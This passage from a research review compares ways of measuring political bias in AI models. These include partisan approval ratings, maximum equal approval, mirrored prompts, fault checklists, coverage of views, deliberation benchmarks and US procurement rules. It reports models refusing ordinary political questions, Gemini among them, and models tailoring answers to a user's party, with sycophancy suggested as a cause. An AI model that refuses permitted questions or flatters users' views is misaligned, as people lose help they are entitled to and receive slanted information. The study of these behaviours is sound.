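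Researchers should therefore score the factual claims in an answer separately from its position on the policy. Specialists can check the claims, and researchers can fairly expect the model to report uncertainty where specialists disagree. Equal representation of experts from each side is most justified for judging the policy position, because there is no factual consensus to distort. Even then, the experts' votes and grades don't show whether the wider public on each side would find the answer fair.

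## How opposing groups rate the same answers

Researchers can show the same answer to members of the public on both sides of an issue and compare how fair they rate it. This avoids giving experts authority over questions of value. But people who feel strongly about an issue often see coverage of it as slanted against them, even when others consider it fair.

### The hostile media effect

Psychologists call this tendency the hostile media effect. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) demonstrated it with television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. Christian militiamen had entered the camps after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, and much of the coverage dealt with how far Israel was responsible.

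The researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same six news segments, 36 minutes in all. Beforehand, 68 had described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral.

| Students' judgement of the coverage | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
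| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Vallone and colleagues proposed two causes. First, partisans may hold coverage to different standards. Someone who believes the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side will think a report unfair if it gives both sides equal weight. Second, partisans may notice or remember different content, as the second and third rows of the table suggest. The two camps' ratings of bias still differed after the researchers controlled for the content each student reported, so both causes seem to contribute.

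Within each camp, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the conflict saw more bias against their own side. Expert panels may therefore show the same effect. However, the most knowledgeable students were also the most emotionally involved, and the study could not fully separate the two influences.

The effect does not always appear. In the same researchers' telephone survey of 160 voters before the 1980 presidential election, 66% said the media had been fair, although 89% of those who saw bias thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of them felt strongly about either candidate.

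The effect is a problem for any measure based on perceived bias because the result depends on who does the rating. The average rating from all 95 partisans in the Beirut study is 4.0, which suggests a slant against Israel. If the two camps are weighted equally, the average is 4.8, which suggests almost no slant. Neither figure shows how fair the coverage was. Complaints from both sides don't prove that it was balanced either, since both might complain about a report that slightly favours one of them.

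Ratings are more informative when opposing groups agree on which side the coverage favours. If the pro-Arab students had also said the coverage was biased against Israel, hostility towards the media could not have explained their answer.

### A lean that both parties see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall found this kind of agreement about language models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The respondents compared answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them. Grimmer told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that respondents were asked which answer was more biased and in which direction, and could also choose "both" or "neither".

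*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies tested, and Democrats in those of seven of the eight. Some of these leans must have been very small, because the average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

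OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, about four times as strong as that of Google's models. Fox Business gives the scores for one model from each company, where negative numbers mean a slant towards Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 and seemed to favour Democrats on 27 topics and neither party on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02 and seemed to favour Democrats on six topics, Republicans on three and neither on 21.

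The hostile media effect predicts that Democrats would see a slant towards Republicans, so it cannot explain why they also saw a left lean. It may still have affected how strong the lean seemed to each group, as Republicans rated it stronger than Democrats did.

The researchers later repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports that Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in every model, but that Democrats also saw it in three of the five major models. Grok had the strongest perceived left lean. NewsBench tested a newer version of Grok with different questions and found that most of the model's slanted answers leaned right, so a finding about one version of a model may not apply to the next.

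Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to be neutral. The new answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", and people rated them as less slanted and higher in quality. Polarization Research Lab reports that the perceived left lean fell most among Republicans. On the death penalty, for example, a model from Alibaba had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that American states remain divided.

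Democrats, Republicans and independents also gave higher quality ratings to answers that raters had judged unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans generally want neutral answers to contested political questions rather than answers that echo their views. Part of this correlation may arise because people who dislike an answer are quicker to call it slanted.

These ratings measure whether an answer seems to favour a party, which is only part of what makes it acceptable. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may show no slant and still satisfy nobody, so they propose a standard that rewards answers for pleasing both sides.

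### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues start from the idea, taken from mediation research, that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of people on both sides of a conflict. They also draw on John Stuart Mill's view that people should hear opposing arguments in their most persuasive form, and on John Rawls's idea that people should choose fair rules without knowing what position they will occupy in society.

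Their definition has three parts. The first is the approval score, the average rating that people on one side give an answer. Participants say how far they agree with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers convert "strongly disagree" to 0, "disagree" to 0.25, "neither" to 0.5, "agree" to 0.75 and "strongly agree" to 1.

The second is the Pareto frontier. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's.

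The third is maximum equal approval, the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

maximum equal approval = the answer *y* on the frontier that minimises |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|

Here *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) are the two sides' approval scores for answer *y*. The table shows an invented example with five possible answers to one question.

| Answer | Approval from side 1 | Approval from side 2 | Gap | On the frontier? |
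|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for side 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Argues for side 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Presents both cases, but favours side 2 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Presents both cases equally | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Refuses to discuss the issue | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | No |

The refusal has the smallest gap between the two sides' ratings, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer either of the answers that present both cases. The fourth answer achieves maximum equal approval.

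If writers could adjust an answer in tiny steps, the frontier would be a continuous curve. Along it, one side's approval would rise as the other's fell, and the two would be equal at exactly one point. Minimising the gap between the sides would then pick the same answer as maximising the approval of the less satisfied side.

With only a few answers to choose from, the two rules can pick different ones. Suppose one answer scores 0.62 with one side and 0.80 with the other, and a second answer scores 0.63 and 0.61. Both are on the frontier. The smallest-gap rule picks the second answer, which lowers one side's score by 0.19 and raises the other's by 0.01. The rule that maximises the lower score picks the first. In Stray and colleagues' data, the choice of rule made little difference.

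### The PARETO experiment

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 American policy issues that turn mainly on values, such as abortion, gun control and deportation. They called the resulting dataset PARETO. For each issue, they adapted ten questions from Reddit posts, two in each of five categories from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. (They had to write one neutral question themselves.)

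Each of the 200 questions had eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, written with little instruction beyond a length of 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three. It wrote an argument for each side, then condensed the two into a balanced answer with a short introduction, a paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs. Half of the balanced answers put the "for" side first.

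The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans online. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues, then read one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it, and rated it on seven statements, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval from the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue, and the number of issues on which each kind of answer achieved maximum equal approval.

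| Kind of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier (of 20 issues) | Maximum equal approval (of 20 issues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
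| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

Every default answer except Grok's was clearly more popular with liberals. The balanced answer did best on 12 of the 20 issues, and the gap between the two sides averaged only 0.01. Participants on both sides approved of the balanced answer about 8% less than an answer that argued only for their own side.

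On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. That is a modest score, closer to "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) than to "agree" (0.75), but it shows that opponents can tolerate the same answer. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 with both sides.

Liberals and conservatives gave Grok's default answers almost the same score overall, but liberals rated them higher on abortion and conservatives rated them higher on deportation. The published averages imply a typical gap between the two sides of about 0.09 points on any one issue, compared with about 0.03 for the balanced answer. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other kind of answer would have scored higher with one side without scoring lower with the other.

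Only GPT-5.4 was instructed to give a balanced answer, so that answer's success does not show that GPT-5.4 is fairer than the other four models. Its default answers had the largest liberal lean in the table. The results for single issues are also uncertain. For each issue, about 93 people on each side rated each kind of answer. If ratings within a side have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the sides has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09, so some small differences between answers may be due to chance.

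Answers also got significantly lower approval when the user's question was worded in a politically or emotionally charged way than when it was worded neutrally. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used questions without an obvious slant, so their study could not measure this difference.

### When people reject the other side's case

The average loss of approval was 8%, but some losses were much larger. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued only their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers complained that "There are not two sides of this coin".

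Because both sides got equal space, Stray and colleagues attribute the large losses to people who object to hearing the other side at all. But paragraphs of equal length can differ in strength, and GPT-5.4 wrote both. If it made a weak case against abortion, conservatives had another reason to rate the answer lower. Asking committed advocates to write or approve their own side's paragraph would help separate the two explanations.

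Traces of the hostile media effect also appear in the participants' comments. Only 4% of ratings of balanced answers were very low, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones. But an automated classifier found complaints of one-sidedness in 45% of the comments that accompanied the very low ratings of balanced answers, so about 2% of people who read a balanced answer strongly disliked it and called it one-sided. The effect on overall approval was small, perhaps because most participants felt less strongly about their issues than the students in the Beirut study did.

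Fairness ratings have a different weakness in that people consider a one-sided answer fair when it argues their own side. Participants agreed that "This AI response is fair" almost as often when they read the balanced answer as when they read one that argued only their side, with a difference of 2% or less. Stray and colleagues present this as good news, because a model can give balanced answers with almost no loss in perceived fairness. But a company that asked only its supporters whether its model was fair would learn almost nothing about whether the model was balanced.

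All seven statements produced similar patterns, whether they concerned approval, fairness, bias, trust or willingness to use the model again. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence that approval also measures trust. It could equally mean that how much people like an answer overall affects all their other ratings of it, in which case the ratings can't show which quality of the answer they liked.

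### Sides that do not match parties

PARETO groups people by their position on each issue. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall grouped them by party, which can hide disagreement within a party.

Suppose an answer argues against the death penalty, and opponents of the death penalty rate the answer 0.8 while supporters rate it 0.4. If Democrats are evenly split on the issue and 75% of Republicans support the death penalty, average approval is 0.60 among Democrats and 0.50 among Republicans. The parties differ by only 0.10, although the two sides of the issue differ by 0.40.

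Stray and colleagues found that most participants took the liberal position on some of the study's four issues and the conservative position on others. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had especially little to do with the left–right divide. The models' leans also varied by issue, and most default answers on school vouchers and hate speech were more popular with the conservative side. Moving every answer slightly to the right would therefore worsen the imbalance on those two issues.

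The method requires someone to define the sides. The researchers searched archives of opinion polls for a common question that captured the main disagreement on each issue, such as "Should abortion be legal?" They grouped people who would ban nearly all abortions with people who would ban most of them, so an answer could score well with that side while offending its strictest members.

For issues with more than two sides, Stray and colleagues suggest choosing positions according to how many people hold them. If an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded group making up at least a quarter of the population would be represented. A view held by 3% of people might be left out, even if specialists consider it the best supported.

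Equal approval also gives a small side as much weight as a large one. Critics of such formal equality argue that it preserves existing advantages when one side has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that the less powerful side is often smaller and so gains from equal weight, and that people often dispute which side has more power. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be better.

### Demographic groups and what averages hide

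People on the same side of an issue may still differ by age, sex or ethnicity in what they find unfair or harmful. Google's DICES dataset, released in 2023, made these differences easier to study. Many people rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations, and the dataset kept each person's ratings and demographic details instead of merging the ratings into one label. Fleisig also treats disagreement among users as useful information for training and evaluating models in a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley.

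Demographic differences in PARETO were small. Age, sex, ethnicity, student status and employment almost never had a statistically detectable effect after Stray and colleagues accounted for the issue, the kind of answer and the participant's side. This is good evidence that a person's position on an issue affects approval more than these characteristics do. It does not show that demographic groups agree about harm, because participants rated approval and fairness rather than harm, and the issues did not include topics such as self-harm or ethnic slurs.

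The analysis also estimated one average effect for each group across all 20 issues, so opposite effects on different issues could cancel out. An approval score can also hide disagreement within a side. A score of 0.60 could mean that 40% of people agreed with "I approve of this AI response" and 60% were neutral, or that 60% strongly agreed and 40% strongly disagreed. Reporting the share of each side that strongly disapproves would distinguish these cases.

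### Ratings when people know the source

PARETO's participants did not know which company's model they were rating, but ordinary users know whose model they are using and may have heard that it is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of a warning about bias on 2,144 Americans. Each participant discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT that tried to persuade them of the consensus view among economists.

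Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other party's side. A stronger version added information about the possible politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans) or Donald Trump (for Democrats).

Both warnings made Democrats and Republicans more likely to say afterwards that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The stronger warning also made the conversation 28% less persuasive. Agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw that warning, compared with 1.20 points among people who saw no warning. Warned participants also wrote and argued more.

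The researchers assigned the warnings at random, so a difference in ChatGPT's politics cannot explain why warned participants saw more bias. Perceived bias therefore depends partly on a model's reputation. An answer that opposing groups approve of equally in a blind test might lose that equal approval once people know who made the model. Blind ratings are better for judging the text, but they predict whether people will trust the product less well than ratings made with the source visible.

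Outside experiments, people on opposing sides may not see the same answer. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit of ChatGPT, stored memory moved answers slightly towards the user's party. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone. Each user might approve of a personalised answer without knowing that the other side received a different one. To detect this, a test of equal approval would need to show each answer to both sides.

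### Approval and truth

The most serious objection to maximum equal approval is that people can approve of falsehoods. An answer might win both sides' approval by leaving out an unwelcome fact or repeating a mistake they share.

Stray and colleagues reply that they designed the standard for disputes about values, and that most real controversies involve values even when they seem to be about facts. People may disagree, for instance, about which sources deserve trust. They also expect each side to mark down answers that mislead in the other's favour. If an answer misleads readers in favour of gun control, supporters of gun rights should notice and rate it lower, which would move the point of equal approval towards a more accurate answer. They cite research showing that partisan motives can help volunteers check facts, but they have not tested whether the same happens with approval ratings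 of AI answers and leave that question to future work.

The argument is plausible for falsehoods that help one side and the other side can recognise, but much weaker for errors that both sides believe. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's initial sample, 93% of people held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, including the idea that "Buy American" policies make the country richer. If both sides hold such a belief, neither has a reason to object to an answer that repeats it, and an answer that corrects it could lose approval from both.

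Ratings of perceived slant have the same problem. Hall told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant, and that a model might seem biased simply by saying it will stick to the facts. In *AI's Political Architecture*, he cites a 2024 answer in which Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more.

Researchers could test Stray and colleagues' reply by adding a false claim to some copies of an answer. Some claims would favour one side, and others would be popular with both. If approval fell only when a claim favoured the side opposing the rater's, the two sides would be catching each other's falsehoods but missing the ones they share.

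## Competing definitions of a less biased answer

Equal approval is one of at least seven definitions of "less biased" now in use, and the US government has written another into its rules for buying AI. Each definition is reasonable, but the same answers can rank differently depending on which one is used.

Most of the studies described so far define a less biased answer as one closer to expert judgement. The best argument for this definition is that experts know the evidence, which helps on questions of fact but not on questions of value. Several other definitions try to avoid anyone having to decide which answer is right.

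### Equal treatment of mirrored requests

Researchers can compare how a model treats opposing sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called paired prompts, in which a model gets two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 mostly American topics. The tasks ranged from persuasive essays to funny stories.

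Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. A pair counted as even-handed if both responses were helpful and similar in depth and strength of evidence. The grader also recorded refusals and whether each response acknowledged opposing arguments.

| Model | Even-handedness | Responses that acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
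| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The best argument for this definition is that nobody has to decide which side is right or where the political centre lies to use it. People on both sides also have an interest in getting equally good help.

Equal help does not guarantee balanced content. Gemini scored highest for even-handedness but was one of the two models least likely to mention opposing views. Many prompts asked for an argument or a persuasive essay, and two equally one-sided essays count as even-handed.

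Using Claude to grade Claude is a weakness, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Agreement between the models could reflect a shared bias. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 also sometimes wrongly passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

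In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version of the idea. They paired subjects that play similar roles on each side, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each one. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering to criticise particular doctrines and movements instead. An automated judge checked each pair for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats for only one side, and scored how consistent the framing was.

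The seven leading models in the main comparison scored between 25% and 47%, far below most of Anthropic's figures. The stricter checklist probably explains much of the difference, as Anthropic warns that fewer models will pass a test that compares more features. Some inconsistency between answers about Obama and Reagan is also legitimate, because the two presidents did different things. Two answers to the same question also vary, and this variation accounted for about two thirds of the apparent bias in *Poli-Bias*.

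Phan and colleagues added a second score, Helpfulness Consistency, to catch models that seem fair only because they hedge every answer. Despite its name, this score averages the helpfulness of individual responses, so a model that scores 100% on left-wing subjects and 60% on right-wing ones gets 80%, the same as a model that scores 80% on both.

### An absence of listed faults

A company can also list the ways in which an answer might be biased and count how often they occur. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five:

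- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for only one
- refusing a political question without a good reason

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was rare on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

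The main advantage of a list is that it shows developers what to fix. If a model's problem is stating opinions as its own, they can train against that without deciding where the centre lies. But the score doesn't show which side a model favours. OpenAI also wrote the rules, the questions and the reference answers, and used its model to do the grading. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* criticises the company for giving outsiders no way to reproduce the test. Anthropic, by contrast, published its dataset and grading instructions.

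OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. It could be up to 1% if one response in 100 were political, or up to 10% if one in 1,000 were.

### Both sides, or every reasonable view

The Washington Post used a simpler definition, which counts an answer as balanced if it includes an argument from each side. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes how the newspaper asked six models the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study. The instructions limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results by model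 version.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (from the right-wing platform Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

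This definition is easy to understand, and readers can check a verdict by looking at the answer. It also fits the preference for neutral answers that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found among Americans.

The main problem is the thirty-word limit, which leaves room for about one argument per side. A model that would set out both cases in three paragraphs may give only a conclusion. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that the test does not reflect normal use and that Claude usually has more room for context. OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The newspaper asked each question five times and found stable results, but repeating a prompt doesn't test how a longer answer would have scored.

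Some of the questions were also poor tests of political leaning. Only Gemini offered an argument for the United States conquering new territory for resources. Many conservatives would presumably oppose conquest too, so rejecting it is weak evidence of a left lean.

Presenting both sides can also hide a preference. A test that checks only whether both cases appear would miss the lean in an answer that spends 25 words on one and five on the other. It would also miss the lean of a model that lists both cases and then always recommends the left-wing policy.

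Many issues have more than two sides, so some researchers measure how many of the reasonable views an answer covers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) do this with OvertonScore, named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. Suppose people hold four reasonable views on immigration: admit more workers, admit more refugees, keep current numbers, or admit fewer people of every kind. An answer that gives only "more" and "fewer" covers both sides but leaves out people who want more refugees and fewer workers, and people who want no change.

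The best defence of coverage is that it protects people whose views match neither party's. Someone must still decide which views are reasonable and how finely to divide them, and an answer that covers ten views may be too long to read. A model could also cover every view and still make one sound foolish.

### What informed citizens conclude

All of these definitions apply to the text of an answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) looks instead at the answer's effect on readers. Its standard comes from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers survey the participants' opinions before and after this process.

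Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They then asked 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models. Three quarters of the participants discussed the same subjects as the proposals, and the control group discussed travel.

The models tended to move opinions in the same direction as deliberation had. The link was statistically significant for political proposals (p = 0.02) and proposals about AI chatbots (p = 0.01), and did not appear in the control group. But deliberation had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale, while talking to a model barely changed it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy may be the reason, but did not test this.

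The strongest argument for this standard is that people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinions should move, as long as they agree that deliberation is a fair way to change minds. The standard also separates influence from bias, since people who learn something from a model may change their views for good reasons.

A match with a deliberative poll does not prove that the model's answers were fair, because a slanted answer could move people in the same direction as a balanced discussion. Experts choose the briefing material for these polls, so any lean they share could bias the standard. The polls also go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. They advise against training models to match the polls, because a model might sometimes inform people better than deliberation does.

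### The US government's definition

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that developers built according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means accuracy, objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".

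Under the order, a neutral model is nonpartisan and does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

This definition depends largely on what the developer intended and disclosed. A model that leans left because of its training data, without its developer intending it, would be biased under most of the definitions above, but the developer has not intentionally encoded a partisan judgement. A developer could also build in a lean and comply with that part of the rule by publishing it. The best argument for this approach is that a company can control what it intends and discloses, but may not be able to achieve perfect balance. Its weakness is that the only ideology named as an example is one that conservatives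 oppose.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo of 11 December 2025, sets out how agencies should apply the order. It restates the definition without the words "such as DEI". For every new purchase of a language model, agencies must ask for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use prompt pairs on political topics, but the memo sets no pass mark. Under the order, a company that loses a contract for breaking the rules must pay for the removal of its model.

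Both documents were still in effect in late October 2026. Vought's memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions on that memo to its buyers in May. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October describes compliance as mandatory and includes template contract wording.

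The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for much of the government, has softened its own wording. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* describes a June draft that was stricter than the March draft because it required contractors to "ensure" compliance rather than make commercial efforts to comply. In July the software industry group BSA asked the government to use widely available tests instead of its own undisclosed standards.

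The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that it drops most references to the "unbiased AI principles" and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and that people could read it very differently.

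### Three answers to one question

An invented example shows how the definitions conflict. A user asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre at busy times. Most transport experts on a panel say yes. Of three answers, one states the majority view, one gives the cases for and against, and one refuses to discuss the subject. Supporters and opponents of the charge then rate all three.

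| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the experts' view | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Closeness to experts |
| Balances both cases | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Maximum equal approval, both sides presented |
| Refuses | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | Smallest gap in approval |

Each answer is the least biased under at least one definition, so the answers have no single ranking by bias. Collecting more ratings would not settle which is less biased, because the numbers are not in dispute.

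Applying the other definitions requires information that the table lacks. To judge equal treatment, researchers would also have to ask the model for help arguing each side. To apply DeliberationBench's standard, they would need to know how citizens' views changed after discussing the charge. Stating the experts' view might match that shift best if deliberation had made people more favourable to the charge, and worst if it had made them less favourable. Under the executive order, the verdict could depend on whether the developer had deliberately trained the model to favour such charges.

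The definitions partly agree, since only the one based on the size of the gap favours the refusal. Both groups like the refusal least, and OpenAI would count it as a fault unless the model had a good reason for it. A model might satisfy several definitions with an answer that reports what most experts think, explains their reasons and sets out what opponents value. Only a test could show whether opponents would approve of this answer as much as they approve of the balanced one.

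### Grok and Gemini under different definitions

Real models get conflicting verdicts too. Grok and Gemini appear in many of the studies, with results that seem hard to reconcile.

| Study | Task | Standard | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gürdal and Torul | Choose one of five answers on economics | Economists' modal answer | 4.1: 45.2% match, lowest of 15 models | 3.0 Flash: 64.6%, highest |
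| Stray and colleagues | Answer policy questions in 150 words | Approval from conservative and liberal sides | 4.1: 0.60 and 0.61 | 3 Flash: 0.62 and 0.69 |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Answer policy questions | Slant perceived by Americans | Version from 2025: strongest left lean in the second round | 2.5 Pro: almost none in the first round |
| Anthropic | Respond to mirrored requests | Equally helpful responses | 4: 96% | 2.5 Pro: 97% |
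| Phan and colleagues | Argue for and against paired subjects | Consistent framing | 4.1 Fast: 47.4%; 4.3: 25.2% | 3.1 Pro: 40.5% |
| Schaul | Answer policy questions in 30 words | Both sides presented | 4.3: 40% left only | 3.1 Pro: 7% left only |
| Wilde and colleagues | Answer news questions with web search | Experts' neutrality rules | 4.3: 29.9% failed, mostly leaning right | 3.1 Pro: 17.0% failed, mostly leaning left |
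| Bruinsma and colleagues | Write texts on Swedish proposals | Party positions | 4.3: slightly closer to right-wing parties | 2.5 Pro: slightly closer to left-wing parties |
| Dragomir and colleagues | Answer questions about 15 countries | Expert ratings out of 5 | Free version, 2025: 4.59 | Free version, 2025: 4.35 |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Discuss policy with users | Opinion change after deliberation | 4: no clear difference from other models | 2.5 Flash: no clear difference from other models |
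| Brookings | Take two political quizzes | Quiz scales | Version from 2025: moved right on one quiz, left of centre on the other | Version from 2025: refused to answer |

Anthropic's test gives the clearest example of scores that differ only because the definition of bias differs. The same grader judged the same responses by two criteria. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness but only 34% for acknowledging opposing views.

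Grok 4.1 shows a similar conflict, although the tasks were different. It was the model furthest from the economists' modal answers, yet its default answers had the smallest average gap in approval between conservatives and liberals. A company could therefore call it the most or the least biased model, depending on which result it cited.

The model's version matters as well. Phan and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.3 with the same prompts and judge, and the newer model scored about half as high for consistent framing. Because the definition was the same for both, the difference must come from the models, apart from chance. Combining the results for Grok 4, 4.1 and 4.3 into a single verdict on Grok would be a mistake.

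Grok 4.3 leaned left in The Washington Post's test and right in NewsBench, a difference that changes between versions can't explain. The two tests had different questions, instructions and scoring rules. NewsBench let the model search the web and included many prompts with slanted premises, while The Washington Post limited answers to 30 words. Researchers could measure the effect of the scoring rules by scoring one set of answers under both, and the effect of the word limit by repeating The Washington Post's questions without it.

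Gemini's results agree more closely across tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides almost every time in The Washington Post's test, and 83% of its answers passed NewsBench. Most of its NewsBench failures leaned left, which is compatible with the Post's result because an answer can mention both sides and still steer the reader towards one. Gemini also avoids taking sides by refusing to answer. It would not answer Brookings' quizzes, and it declined to vote on 98% of Barmettler's Swiss referendums. Refusing can look neutral in some tests, but it leaves others with no answers to measure.

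Anthropic tested Grok with xAI's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, but tested Gemini without one. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change how even-handed a model is, so a one-point difference between the two models' scores means little.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that full political neutrality in AI is impossible but that developers can approximate it. Brookings summarises the same argument from researchers at Stanford HAI. Training data contains political biases, and users introduce more through how they phrase questions. Moderate positions are also political. For instance, a recommendation to allow abortion up to 15 weeks conflicts with the views of both people who want a ban and people who want no limit.

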